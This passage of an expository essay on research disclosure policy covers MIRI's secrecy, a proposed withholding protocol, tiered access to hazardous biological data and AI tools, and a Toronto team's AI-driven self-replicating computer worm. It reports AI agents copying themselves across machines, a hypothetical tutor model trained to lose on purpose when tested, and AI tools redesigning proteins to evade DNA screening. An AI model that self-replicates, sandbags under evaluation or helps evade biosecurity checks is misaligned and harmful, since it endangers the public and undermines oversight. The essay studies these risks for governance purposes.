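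Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory. MIRI also kept most of its other research private by default, though it published some mathematical work on agents and reasoning. By its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI had become pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. It had made public communication and policy its top priority, while continuing some technical research.

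Secrecy made the failure less useful to others. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it did not work. A new group could spend years repeating the same work. The failure itself does not show that secrecy was a mistake, since ambitious research done openly often fails too.

Researchers who favour openness think that this kind of loss is the usual result of secrecy. In a comment on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), Ben Pace called closed-by-default research a very bad strategy for outreach and for building the field, though MIRI had already said that it was leaving both to others. The work on emergent misalignment is better evidence for openness, because other teams reproduced the effect, explained part of it and found errors within about two years. But it was an easier case, because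 outsiders could repeat the experiment and the risk of misuse was modest. It provides little evidence about whether a theoretical insight that might greatly speed up AI should be public.

### A protocol for withholding results

MIRI decided for itself what to withhold, and outsiders had no way to challenge its decisions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a procedure that would let researchers withhold hazardous material but require them to justify it. Navaie, who works at Lancaster University, wants alignment research to be open by default because an undetected mistake in a safety claim could be disastrous. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent check of its central claim. This measure counts against new findings, since Betley's first paper, for example, could not have cited OpenAI's later replication.

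The procedure begins with what Navaie calls a disclosure ladder. Suppose a university group has trained a chess tutor to lose on purpose whenever it notices that someone is testing it, and has also built a detector for this behaviour. The group could choose among four levels:

| Level | What the group releases | The chess tutor |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data, tests and results, as far as the law allows | Anyone can download everything |
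| L1, public with redactions | The same, without the details that add to a dangerous capability | The paper omits the examples that taught the tutor to hide |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, only to vetted outsiders who agree to conditions | Two other laboratories receive the tutor to check the detector |
| L3, delayed release | A notice and the reasons now, the material later | The tutor becomes public once schools have installed the detector |

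L2 concerns who gets the material and L3 concerns when they get it, so the levels are not strictly ordered, and a group could reasonably use both at once. Navaie compares the approach to that of drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side effects but keep their manufacturing methods private. The comparison works well for a claim about test results, but less well when critics need the model itself to find the mistake, as they did with the models that had lost their conversational ability.

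To withhold anything, the group must convene a committee of at least three people, including the study's principal investigator, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. The committee completes and signs a five-part form. Its members describe who could misuse the material and how, estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be, consider whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, state the level of disclosure, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction.

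The committee then adds an entry to a public log with the level, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering and the names of the members who signed. The paper also lists these names. Anyone can object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the date for reconsidering has passed. After an objection, a new committee reviews the decision, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the first one.

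The requirements increase with the stakes. Researchers doing exploratory work mainly have to label their conjectures and record what is uncertain. If a study will be used to justify releasing an AI system or setting policy, a standing body like an institutional review board must decide on any restriction and keep minutes.

MIRI would have struggled to complete the form because it could not say who would misuse its ideas or how. A strict committee would have told it to publish. A more lenient one would at least have left a public record of the kinds of work MIRI was withholding and when it would reconsider, so other researchers might have had to guess less.

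### Whether the protocol would work

A small laboratory could probably manage one such review. Three people can fill in a five-part form in an afternoon, and the two outsiders could join by video. Finding those outsiders may be harder, since they must understand the hazard, keep it secret and accept public blame if the decision turns out badly. Controlled access is a larger burden because someone has to vet every applicant and look after the material for years, perhaps after the student who made it has left. The H5N1 dispute showed how hard it is to improvise such a system. Navaie acknowledges that the extra work could favour well-funded institutions, and proposes grants for independent checks, shared testing tools and free computing time. At universities with standing committees, such as Zurich and Stanford, laboratories might not have to search for reviewers themselves.

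Giving the investigator a seat on the committee is a more serious weakness. The committee needs to hear from the investigator, who knows the work best but also has a career interest in the outcome. They may want to publish a striking result in full, or to withhold data that would help a rival find a mistake. Navaie does not specify how the committee votes or who chooses the other members. The investigator could veto a restriction if every member must sign, or impose one with the help of a single friendly colleague if a majority is enough. They could also sit on the appeal committee, because only half of its members have to be new. On American institutional review boards, a member with a conflicting interest may supply information but may not otherwise take part in the review. Navaie's committee could adopt the same rule and add a third independent member.

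The procedure also deals mainly with excessive secrecy. The committee meets only when a group wants to withhold something, so a researcher who sees no danger, or does not want to see it, can publish everything without consulting anyone. The committee also does not decide whether the group should do the experiment. Sean Ekins and Fabio Urbina would have needed outside agreement to keep their list of toxic molecules private, but not to generate it. Because the log must show that the withheld material exists, the procedure does not protect against an idea hazard.

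Navaie reports no case in which a committee has used the procedure, but does report a trial of the scoring system for the wider code of research practice that includes the procedure. Navaie scored eight well-known alignment papers, and a second person scored three of them and agreed on 83% of the individual scores. This suggests that different people can apply the scoring system in roughly the same way, but the trial did not test whether a committee would make good decisions about hazardous material. A trial with a journal, funder or laboratory is the last of four planned stages, and Navaie calls the code a proposal until the later stages are complete. Navaie also doubts that laboratories will adopt the code alone while their competitors avoid the burden, and suggests that conferences and funders require it first.

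## Tiered access to hazardous biological data

For a biology paper published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft and a small non-profit set up the kind of controlled access Navaie describes. Since then, other researchers have proposed tiered access for whole categories of virus data and for AI tools trained on that data.

The biology paper was about checks on DNA orders. A scientist who wants to study a protein usually orders DNA that encodes it from a commercial manufacturer. Many manufacturers check the customer and use software to look for similarities between the order and known toxins and pathogens. More than 40 companies and other organisations in ten countries coordinate this work through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The checks matter because a dangerous protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

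### The Paraphrase Project

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann to find out whether freely available AI tools could defeat the software that screens nucleic acid orders for biosecurity risks. They found that such tools could redesign a dangerous protein so that the software often failed to recognise it. Their internal report is dated 27 October 2023. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, expands on that report.

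The two men kept the result confidential and told people in stages. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they first told the leaders of two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, who could test the designs against their own software. They also sent the report to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. A biosecurity official at the White House science office called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computer security term for a weakness that defenders do not know about and so have had no time to fix. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and organised the response as they would for a serious software flaw, with a small emergency team to prepare a repair before anyone announced the problem.

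Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, a company that makes screening software, asked whom the team could safely tell. They decided they could tell anyone who had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment in a few hours. Beal said there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them". This is a sensible test of uplift, but it doesn't identify the people who most need to know, such as the managers of a DNA company with no AI specialists.

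The team grew to 12 people, most of them from DNA manufacturers, screening firms and Microsoft. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham was the only member from a university. They worked in confidence for ten months. The first repair dealt with a single toxin, so they widened the test to 72 proteins to see whether it worked on others. The updated programs caught an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work, according to the December 2024 online version of *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues.

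Around July 2024, the team told the rest of the consortium about the flaw and the fix at the same time. Until then, companies outside the team had unknowingly been running flawed software. Telling them earlier would have spread the secret to dozens of organisations before there was a fix to install. James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the consortium, told Microsoft's research podcast that members were grateful the team had waited until it had a fix.

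The 97% figure is an average across several programs and covers only the designs most likely to work according to computer predictions. The team did not make the proteins to test whether they worked. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues have since approached that question using harmless proteins as stand-ins, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. A similar substitute might have let Ekins and Urbina avoid producing their list of nerve agents. The repair will also become outdated. Diggans pointed out that the AI tools in the study were two years old by the time the paper appeared, and he would like someone to repeat the exercise every six months.

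Much of the handling depended on whom Horvitz knew. He could reach chief executives and White House officials within weeks, and a doctoral student with the same finding probably could not. The government coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would help such a student. Tessa Alexanian is the technical lead at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that took part in the project. She wants IBBIS to build a similar route so that, before a paper comes out, AI developers can warn the people who have to respond.

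### How IBBIS controls the withheld material

Before publishing, the team asked government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts how much to reveal, and received conflicting advice. Some wanted everything published so that others could reproduce the work and build better defences, while others feared that any detail would help an attacker. The team submitted a manuscript that left out the most sensitive details and explained why, but the peer reviewers still asked for some of them.

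The team and the journal agreed that IBBIS would keep the sensitive material and give it to people who qualify. Alexanian, also an author of the paper, described three tiers. The lowest contains the redesigned protein sequences. The middle tier adds a record of which sequences the screening software caught, which would be more useful to someone trying to evade the software. The highest contains the code.

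The authors sorted the material by asking how much each item would help someone who meant harm, beyond what they could already do with AI tools that anyone can download. Asking this also led them to publish more, and the *Science* paper includes much that the December 2024 version left out. Alexanian said that scientists who had signed a public pledge on responsible protein design found the work more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data.

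Under the scheme described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. People without an affiliation can explain why they have none. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose what they receive. IBBIS aims to reject only applicants who give it a reason to, and it sends anyone it rejects a list of the reasons and an invitation to dispute them.

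Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. IBBIS can declassify material once the risks subside. Navaie's form would require a date or test for this, but Microsoft's description gives neither. The journal's editors accepted the whole arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

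The officials who tried to redact the H5N1 papers had no such system for sending details to those who needed them. The Paraphrase team also had an easier problem, because it had a fix in place before it published and the people who clearly needed the material were a fairly small group of screening specialists, not every laboratory that monitors wild birds. A Toronto group that built a computer worm in 2026 also chose vetted access for its code.

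One weakness of the scheme is that it is not independent of the paper's authors. A scientist who suspects a mistake in the paper has to apply to an organisation whose technical lead helped write it, under a programme funded by the lead authors' employer. A rejected applicant has to appeal to the same organisation. The committee may be fair, but that would be easier to believe if outsiders reviewed applications and heard appeals.

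Cost is another difficulty. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes an unnamed small organisation whose situation closely matches that of IBBIS. The organisation expected to spend staff time on every applicant, and it might also have to pay lawyers to draft agreements and check export controls. Few university laboratories have a sponsor like Microsoft to pay for this.

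The scheme also cannot take back a copy once someone has it. A non-disclosure agreement gives IBBIS grounds to act against someone who leaks the code, but it cannot undo the leak. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes the same point about biological data on the open web. Every approved application creates another copy that someone could steal or lose. IBBIS can reduce this risk by giving people only the tier they need, and could nearly eliminate it by letting researchers work with the material without holding a copy.

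### Biosecurity Data Levels

That second option is part of a larger proposal. IBBIS controls access to the material behind one paper, whereas *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for new virus data in general. Its coauthors include Michael Imperiale, the virologist who thought publication was far too late to stop dangerous work. Scientists would classify data before collecting it.

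A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from them. Each higher level adds controls to those of the level below. The name resembles laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers on the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Condition for access | Examples of added controls |
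|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access | Logs of who used the data, download limits, alerts about unusual use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals reach new hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden watermarks |
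| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause severe illness, or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of the intended use | A secure research environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, fuller records of where data came from |

A watermark is a hidden marker that helps officials trace a leaked file to its source. A decoy is a fake record that honest researchers would have no reason to open, so opening it raises an alarm. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that several of these tools are immature. For instance, watermarks may not survive editing, and a badly designed decoy could end up in an honest researcher's work.

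A secure research environment is the best protection against copying because researchers do not download the data. They submit a program, and the operator runs it on the data and releases only checked results. British health researchers already study patients' records this way through OpenSAFELY. For the most hazardous virus data, a researcher could train an AI model inside the environment but could not take its parameters out. Nobody has yet shown that this works for training large AI models, which need far more computing power than a statistical study of patients. Other scientists would also need access to the environment to check a model trained there.

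Suppose a university group studies a virus that makes dogs in boarding kennels cough. The group's first file holds kennel layouts, weather data and recordings of the coughs. It is BDL-0, so the group posts it online. The second file holds the genomes of viruses from 300 dogs. Because these viruses infect eukaryotes, the file is BDL-1, and people who download it must register and accept a daily limit. The third file records which strains also infected cats and foxes. If the virus belongs to a family that could cause a pandemic in animals, this file is BDL-2, and users must prove who they are.

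Then some of the kennel staff start coughing, and the group makes a fourth file that links each strain to how ill people became. This file is BDL-3. A student at another university who wants to train a model on it must get the project approved, submit a program and wait for the results. The fifth file describes a variant that spreads between people more easily than any natural strain. If the family could cause a human pandemic, this file is BDL-4, and the group's colleagues down the corridor must pass a screening before working with it.

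The rules would apply only to new data. If another laboratory posted 50 genomes of the same virus ten years ago, those would stay open even though the group's own 300 would not. This exception is practical, because nobody can retrieve files that thousands of people have already copied. But the lower levels would protect little at first, because so many virus genomes are already public.

### Who would decide, and how to appeal

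Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The scientist in charge of a study would propose a level before collecting data, ideally using a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would review the proposal by a guaranteed deadline, and the board itself would handle the more worrying experiments. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. For example, if the committee put the kennel group's third file at BDL-3, the group could argue on appeal that the file concerned only animals.

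Bloomfield and colleagues designed the procedure partly in response to complaints about NIH, whose committees control access to human genetic data. The committees can take months to decide, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Some scientists find the decisions arbitrary or suspect the committees of blocking unpopular lines of research. Bloomfield and colleagues also don't think that an agency should police the scientists it funds, or that the rules should cover only scientists with federal grants. They would accept rules from NIH as a stopgap if Congress were slow to act.

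They also criticise existing policy on dual-use research for relying on what scientists can "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment, because people judge this differently. But the definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use almost the same phrase. The board is supposed to replace that phrase with objective criteria, such as named virus families and amounts of data. Until it does, two committees could easily put the same file at different levels. But precise criteria would bring back the problem that Sam Weiss Evans saw in lists of known threats.

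Axios overstated support for the proposal when it reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to the abstract of the *Science* article, they endorsed a general appeal to prevent harmful uses of AI in biology. The appeal followed a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

### Whether leaving data out makes a model safer

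Controls on data are worthwhile only if a model needs the data to become dangerous. The best evidence comes from two AI models whose developers left some of this data out of training. ESM3, which designs proteins, did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its training data contained no viral proteins. Evo 2 is trained on genomes, much as a chatbot's model is trained on text. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model performed poorly at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function.

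Some of the people behind the data levels then tested whether the exclusion would last. They gave Evo 2 further training on viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting other human viruses it had not seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Adding the data improved the abilities that leaving them out had weakened, which strengthens the case that the data matter. The experiment also shows that the exclusion is easy to reverse in an open-weight model. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* raises the same objection about the first Evo model, and adds that only a handful of biological design tools have any such safeguard. The experiment does not show that a retrained model could design a working virus.

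The data levels would not have prevented this retraining, because the sequences were already public. They are meant to protect functional data, which link a virus's genes to what the virus does, such as how easily it spreads. These data are expensive to produce, and *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies their scarcity as a current barrier to more capable models. If scientists restricted access to the most sensitive functional data, developers could release models with less worry about what someone might later train them on. Researchers who value open models might therefore prefer controls on a narrow set of data to controls on the models.

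The plan could fail if models learn to infer function from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences how well a virus will function, and they say the levels would need revision if this approach generalised. The restrictions may also become less effective as laboratory robots, some for hire over the internet, make functional data cheaper to collect. However, *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a summary of an interview with Bloomfield and his coauthor Jassi Pannu, notes that most of the data in the top levels come from the United States. American rules could therefore cover most of these data for a time, even if other countries were slow to follow.

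### The problem of outbreaks

Doctors facing a new virus often need the same data that would help someone make a virus worse. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by an academic at the University of Virginia, applies the data levels to the start of the pandemic. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered human cells, and vaccine developers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Many of those studies might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

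Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this and would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But somebody has to decide that an outbreak is significant, and in January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread. A panel that took three weeks to meet would have delayed research when speed mattered most. The post expresses admiration for the proposal but asks for an exception that does not wait on a committee.

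One solution would be to let restrictions on a pathogen's data lapse automatically as soon as a health agency reported an unexplained cluster of human cases, and to require the board to act to restore them. This would save time, but false alarms would cause some hazardous data to be released permanently. For a virus already infecting people, releasing data unnecessarily is probably better than releasing it late, because a delay harms patients immediately, while misuse of the data would still require someone with the skill and intent to make a weapon.

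### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

The NTI report covers the models and leaves most questions about data to others. Carter and Butchello interviewed developers, funders and other experts, and proposed four levels of risk. At each level, the checks on users depend on whether they want a full copy of the model or only want to query it through an interface on the developer's computers.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have a full copy | Who may use the hosted interface |
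|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of many organisms that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one virus used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

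A legitimate user at level 2 needs little more than a working email address and a link to a relevant institution or group. Someone who wants a full copy of a level 3 model might have to show a passport or join a video call, and point to publications or other evidence of being a scientist. Before providing a copy of a level 4 model, the developer would also check the grant or ask a colleague about the project.

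Carter and Butchello's main answer to retraining is a hosted interface, because its users never hold the model's parameters. Ekins and his colleagues had also suggested this for models like MegaSyn. A licence can forbid people who have a full copy of a model to remove its safeguards or pass it on, but it cannot stop someone who is willing to break the licence. Some interfaces let users adapt a model with their own data under supervision. Hosting does not restrict access to models that are already public. Developers also have to protect a model's code and training data, because a skilled group with enough computing power can use them to rebuild it.

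Such systems already exist. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* lets scientists who need to work with restricted keywords or sequences on its platform apply through a short form. Approval may take up to 30 days, which is a minor delay for a three-year project but a serious problem for a peer reviewer with a deadline.

### What tiered access would cost universities

Checks on legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, well-known institutions. Several of the experts who spoke to Carter and Butchello worried about this, particularly for researchers in poorer countries, and one wanted a person rather than an automated filter to judge each application. Free access to a model through an interface can partly offset this bias. A small laboratory may have no computer able to run a large model and nobody who can install it, so a free interface is more useful to it than an open download. The interface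 helps less if the laboratory wants to study the model's internal workings.

New NIH security rules for genetic data shut out a harmless project because they applied to a whole collection instead of the sensitive files in it. Center for Genetics and Society's *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* describes a junior academic who wanted only brain scans and questionnaires from a large study. Because the study also held genetic data, the rules required every user to have compliant servers. His group had none and lost access to the data for two months. Classifying each file separately, as with the five kennel files, would avoid that mistake, but only if the archive can separate them.

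Public money would help pay for secure servers. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared secure environment that small laboratories could use for a fee, and Carter and Butchello ask funders to provide cheap or free hosting. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) suggests replacing US agencies' incompatible data agreements with a single tiered one, so that researchers would at least not have to learn new rules for each archive.

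Funding alone would not make scientists trust the platform. Those abroad might not want to use one run by the United States government, and one of the experts Carter and Butchello consulted thought that some scientists would be afraid to identify themselves, in case their research interests made them a target for intimidation or funding cuts. Investigators can use a log of who asked for which data to identify a thief, but a hostile official can use the same log to find out who is working on an unpopular subject. This is a good reason to keep the logs outside government and delete them after a fixed time, though early deletion would make it harder to trace a leak discovered years later.

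Academic career incentives are a further obstacle. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance (2026)* draws on its author's experience on academic promotion committees. It reports that persuading such committees to give credit for open software took years, and it doubts that most would see a restricted release as a comparable contribution. A researcher who sets up managed access would then do extra work, pay to host the model and get less recognition than a colleague who posted everything. Many journals and funders also require open data for publication or support, though *Science* made an exception for the Paraphrase paper. Universities could change their promotion criteria without waiting for Congress or a new board, and it would cost them very little.

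## The Toronto computer worm (2026)

Computer scientists in Toronto faced many of the same choices about access in 2026, after they built a computer worm. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. One called WannaCry infected more than 300,000 machines in 150 countries in 2017. It depended on a single flaw, so one software update could protect a machine against it. In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, announced the Toronto worm, which used an open-weight model to adapt its attack to each machine, so no single update would stop it.

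Nicolas Papernot, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Toronto, led the team. Its other members came from the same university, the Vector Institute (a Canadian centre for AI research), the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow.

### The question the team wanted to settle

Public debate about AI and hacking in early 2026 focused on the most powerful models. In April, Anthropic limited an early version of Claude Mythos to about 40 organisations that maintain critical computer systems, so they could repair flaws before hackers found them. Many experts assumed that open-weight models were too weak to drive a worm, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Papernot's team doubted this. If the experts were wrong, limits on the strongest models would do nothing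 to stop worms driven by open-weight models, and no company could switch those worms off.

Existing tests could not settle the question. Most gave a model separate hacking puzzles, each on a single computer. A worm has to complete several tasks in a row on many different machines, so a poor score on the puzzles could mean either that the model was harmless or that the test was too narrow.

The team's results show how such a score can mislead. The worm took control of a machine in only 44% of its attempts, but it could try again. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 82% of the time (1 − 0.56³). Real attempts aren't independent, because some machines are harder to break into than others, but a test that allowed one attempt per machine would still have made the worm look much weaker than it was.

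A less dangerous experiment could have answered part of the question. For example, the program could have left a harmless marker on each machine it reached instead of a copy of itself. That would have measured how often it could break in, but not whether it could keep spreading unaided, which was what people doubted. The team probably needed a working worm to answer its question in full. Defenders may not have needed the full answer, since a high rate of break-ins would have justified much the same precautions.

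### Results on a network built to be vulnerable

The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. On average it took control of 73.8% of the network and copied itself to 61.8%, or about 20 machines. The Hacker News (2026) describes the 73.8% as a share of the machines the worm targeted, which would make the share of the whole network somewhat lower. The worm took about five days to reach half the network.

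*A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the worm could also exploit flaws that became public after the model's training had ended. The team set up three extra machines with such flaws and gave the worm access to published descriptions of them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

The network was much easier to attack than most real ones. The team had planted at least one weakness in every machine, installed no active defences and let every machine contact every other. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, called the worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment" in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026). The team largely agrees. It tested whether the worm could exploit realistic weaknesses, not whether the worm could find them among well-protected machines or avoid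 detection. The worm may also have spread faster than it would elsewhere, because it used the laboratory's own processors in the main runs.

The 61.8% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much of a company's network such a worm would infect. But the experiment is good evidence that a small, free model can drive a worm.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue that the main obstacle to creating another worm like WannaCry is obtaining an "elite exploit", a way of breaking into widely used software that gives the attacker extensive control and does not depend on a user making a mistake. They consulted about 20 security experts and forecasters, mostly before Mythos existed. In their model, expected damage from worms would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite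 exploits. The Toronto worm relied on flaws that were already public and on common mistakes such as weak passwords, so it provides little evidence about whether small models can develop such exploits.

### How the team limited the danger

The team began by leaving out of the worm features that make malware hard to detect or remove, such as tools for hiding and instructions to cover its tracks. A stolen copy would therefore have been less useful to a criminal, but the omissions also meant that the experiment could not show whether a stealthier worm would get past defenders.

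In 1988 a graduate student released a worm that he expected to be harmless, and it spread across the early internet. To contain its own worm, the Toronto team ran it only on simulated computers with no direct internet connection and put the controls in the underlying system, where the worm could not reach them. This placement mattered because the worm rewrote its own code several times after failing at a task. Other barriers blocked outgoing traffic and kept the program from starting by accident outside the test network, and automatic monitors checked that the barriers were working. The team considers these precautions sufficient for this worm but expects more capable models to need stronger ones. It recommends that reviewers assess containment plans separately from the scientific results.

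Guan and colleagues say they worked with "all the relevant university research and information security offices". Their public summary does not name the offices or say whether any of them could have stopped the experiment. The team found that this kind of research required new institutional processes, which is unsurprising, since the worm involved no human participants and no organism. Toronto arranged a review anyway. But a one-off review depends heavily on the researchers asking for it, and a more careless group might not ask.

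Before publishing, the team told Canada's national science, security and defence bodies about its findings and asked how to release them without helping attackers. Officials may know from intelligence what hostile groups can already do, which university researchers cannot easily find out. However, the government was not fully independent of the project, because some of the funding came from a grant in partnership with Defence Research and Development Canada, a government agency.

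Guan and colleagues then removed many details from the paper, including the name of the AI model and much of the description of the software around it, and kept the code private. They wanted to leave enough for scientists to take the threat seriously, but not enough to serve as a blueprint.

### Whether outsiders can see the rest

In June, Guan and colleagues wrote that they were working with the university on a vetting process through which qualified researchers could request the code for defensive research. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reported that the university had already established the process, but the lab described only a plan. There seems to have been no later announcement that the process has opened, and the withheld material remains secret until it does. The Paraphrase team, by contrast, had an organisation ready to handle requests when its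 paper came out, with Microsoft paying for it.

The paper's peer-review status is also unclear. The Hacker News described it as under review in June, and Live Science reported on 25 June that it had not yet passed peer review. No journal or conference appears to have announced its acceptance since. Peer reviewers can ask for details that the public version leaves out, and at some security conferences they also consider the ethics of the work.

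### When publication helps defenders

The lab argued that keeping the finding secret would have been unethical, because defenders needed time to prepare. That argument holds only if publication helps defenders more than it helps attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to compare the two effects. Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these arguments applied to AI.

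Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing a discovery adds little risk if attackers would have made it themselves, and little benefit if defenders would have. But they reject the excuse that another research group would soon have published the result. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Shevlane and Dafoe then consider how well each side can use the result. Attackers have to notice the research, understand it and have whatever else they need to apply it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Releasing code brings less skilled people into this zone, because they no longer have to write the program themselves.

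It also matters whether a fix exists and how easily it can spread. Software companies can often send customers a repair within weeks, but locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in lock systems where one master key opens every door in a building, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system in each building. For some knowledge, such as how to enrich uranium for a bomb, hardly any defence can be built.

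Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. One reason is that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which a software update cannot fix. They left out the other benefits of open science, so net harm to security would not by itself show that a paper should stay secret.

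### What attackers already knew

The worm is an unusual case for this framework because it comes from AI research but attacks ordinary software. Guan and colleagues believe similar work is probably under way elsewhere, including among criminals and hostile states. Their public summary gives no evidence for this, though such evidence would be hard to publish.

Other researchers had come close. iTnews reports that in March 2026 a team from five universities in China and Singapore published ClawWorm, a program that spread between AI agents built on one popular framework. *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (Page) describes a separate study by the research group Palisade, in which AI systems copied themselves. In October, Anthropic warned that small, free models might be months away from spreading across everyday devices on their own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic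 says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Papernot told Vennavally-Rao (2026, *Hackers' new weapon could soon hide in your smart home*) that the new part of Anthropic's work was evidence that the AI model would not need one powerful machine.

This makes it plausible that a capable attacker would have had the idea without the Toronto paper. But Anthropic's warning came four months after the paper, so it isn't evidence of what attackers knew before the paper came out. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A criminal gang may learn a great deal from a paper even if a state's hackers learn nothing from it.

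### Who could use the paper

Building such a worm still takes technical expertise, as U of T Engineering News points out, so an amateur could do little with the redacted paper. The people in the Goldilocks zone are probably skilled criminals who had assumed, like many experts, that small models were too weak. They can learn otherwise from the paper's title alone, and redaction can't remove that idea hazard. But without the code, they would still have a lot of work to do. There may be many such people. Halstead and Righetti note that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, and expect many to do so again if it becomes easier.

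Defenders gain more from the warning than from the technical content. The lab lists signs that could help security staff recognise its prototype, but a real attacker could design a worm that did not produce them. The lab also recommends installing updates quickly, using strong passwords, requiring a second form of identification and dividing networks into separate sections, all of which security staff already knew. Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded the security-testing company Dvuln, told Goldman that the research was "an important warning sign rather than a surprise".

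The paper is therefore most useful if it persuades organisations to do what they have been putting off. Gary McGraw, who runs a non-profit that studies AI security, hoped it would, because he thinks security teams are chronically short of money. Ari Herbert-Voss, head of the security start-up RunSybil, thought money might not be the main problem. He said most organisations already have more weaknesses than they can repair and need to know which ones matter to an attacker.

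### Whether there is a fix

Each weakness the worm exploited has a known remedy, and many updates install automatically. In that respect the worm resembles an ordinary software flaw, but no single update can stop it. Updates cannot correct weak passwords, and thousands of organisations would have to act separately, as the owners of buildings with master keys did.

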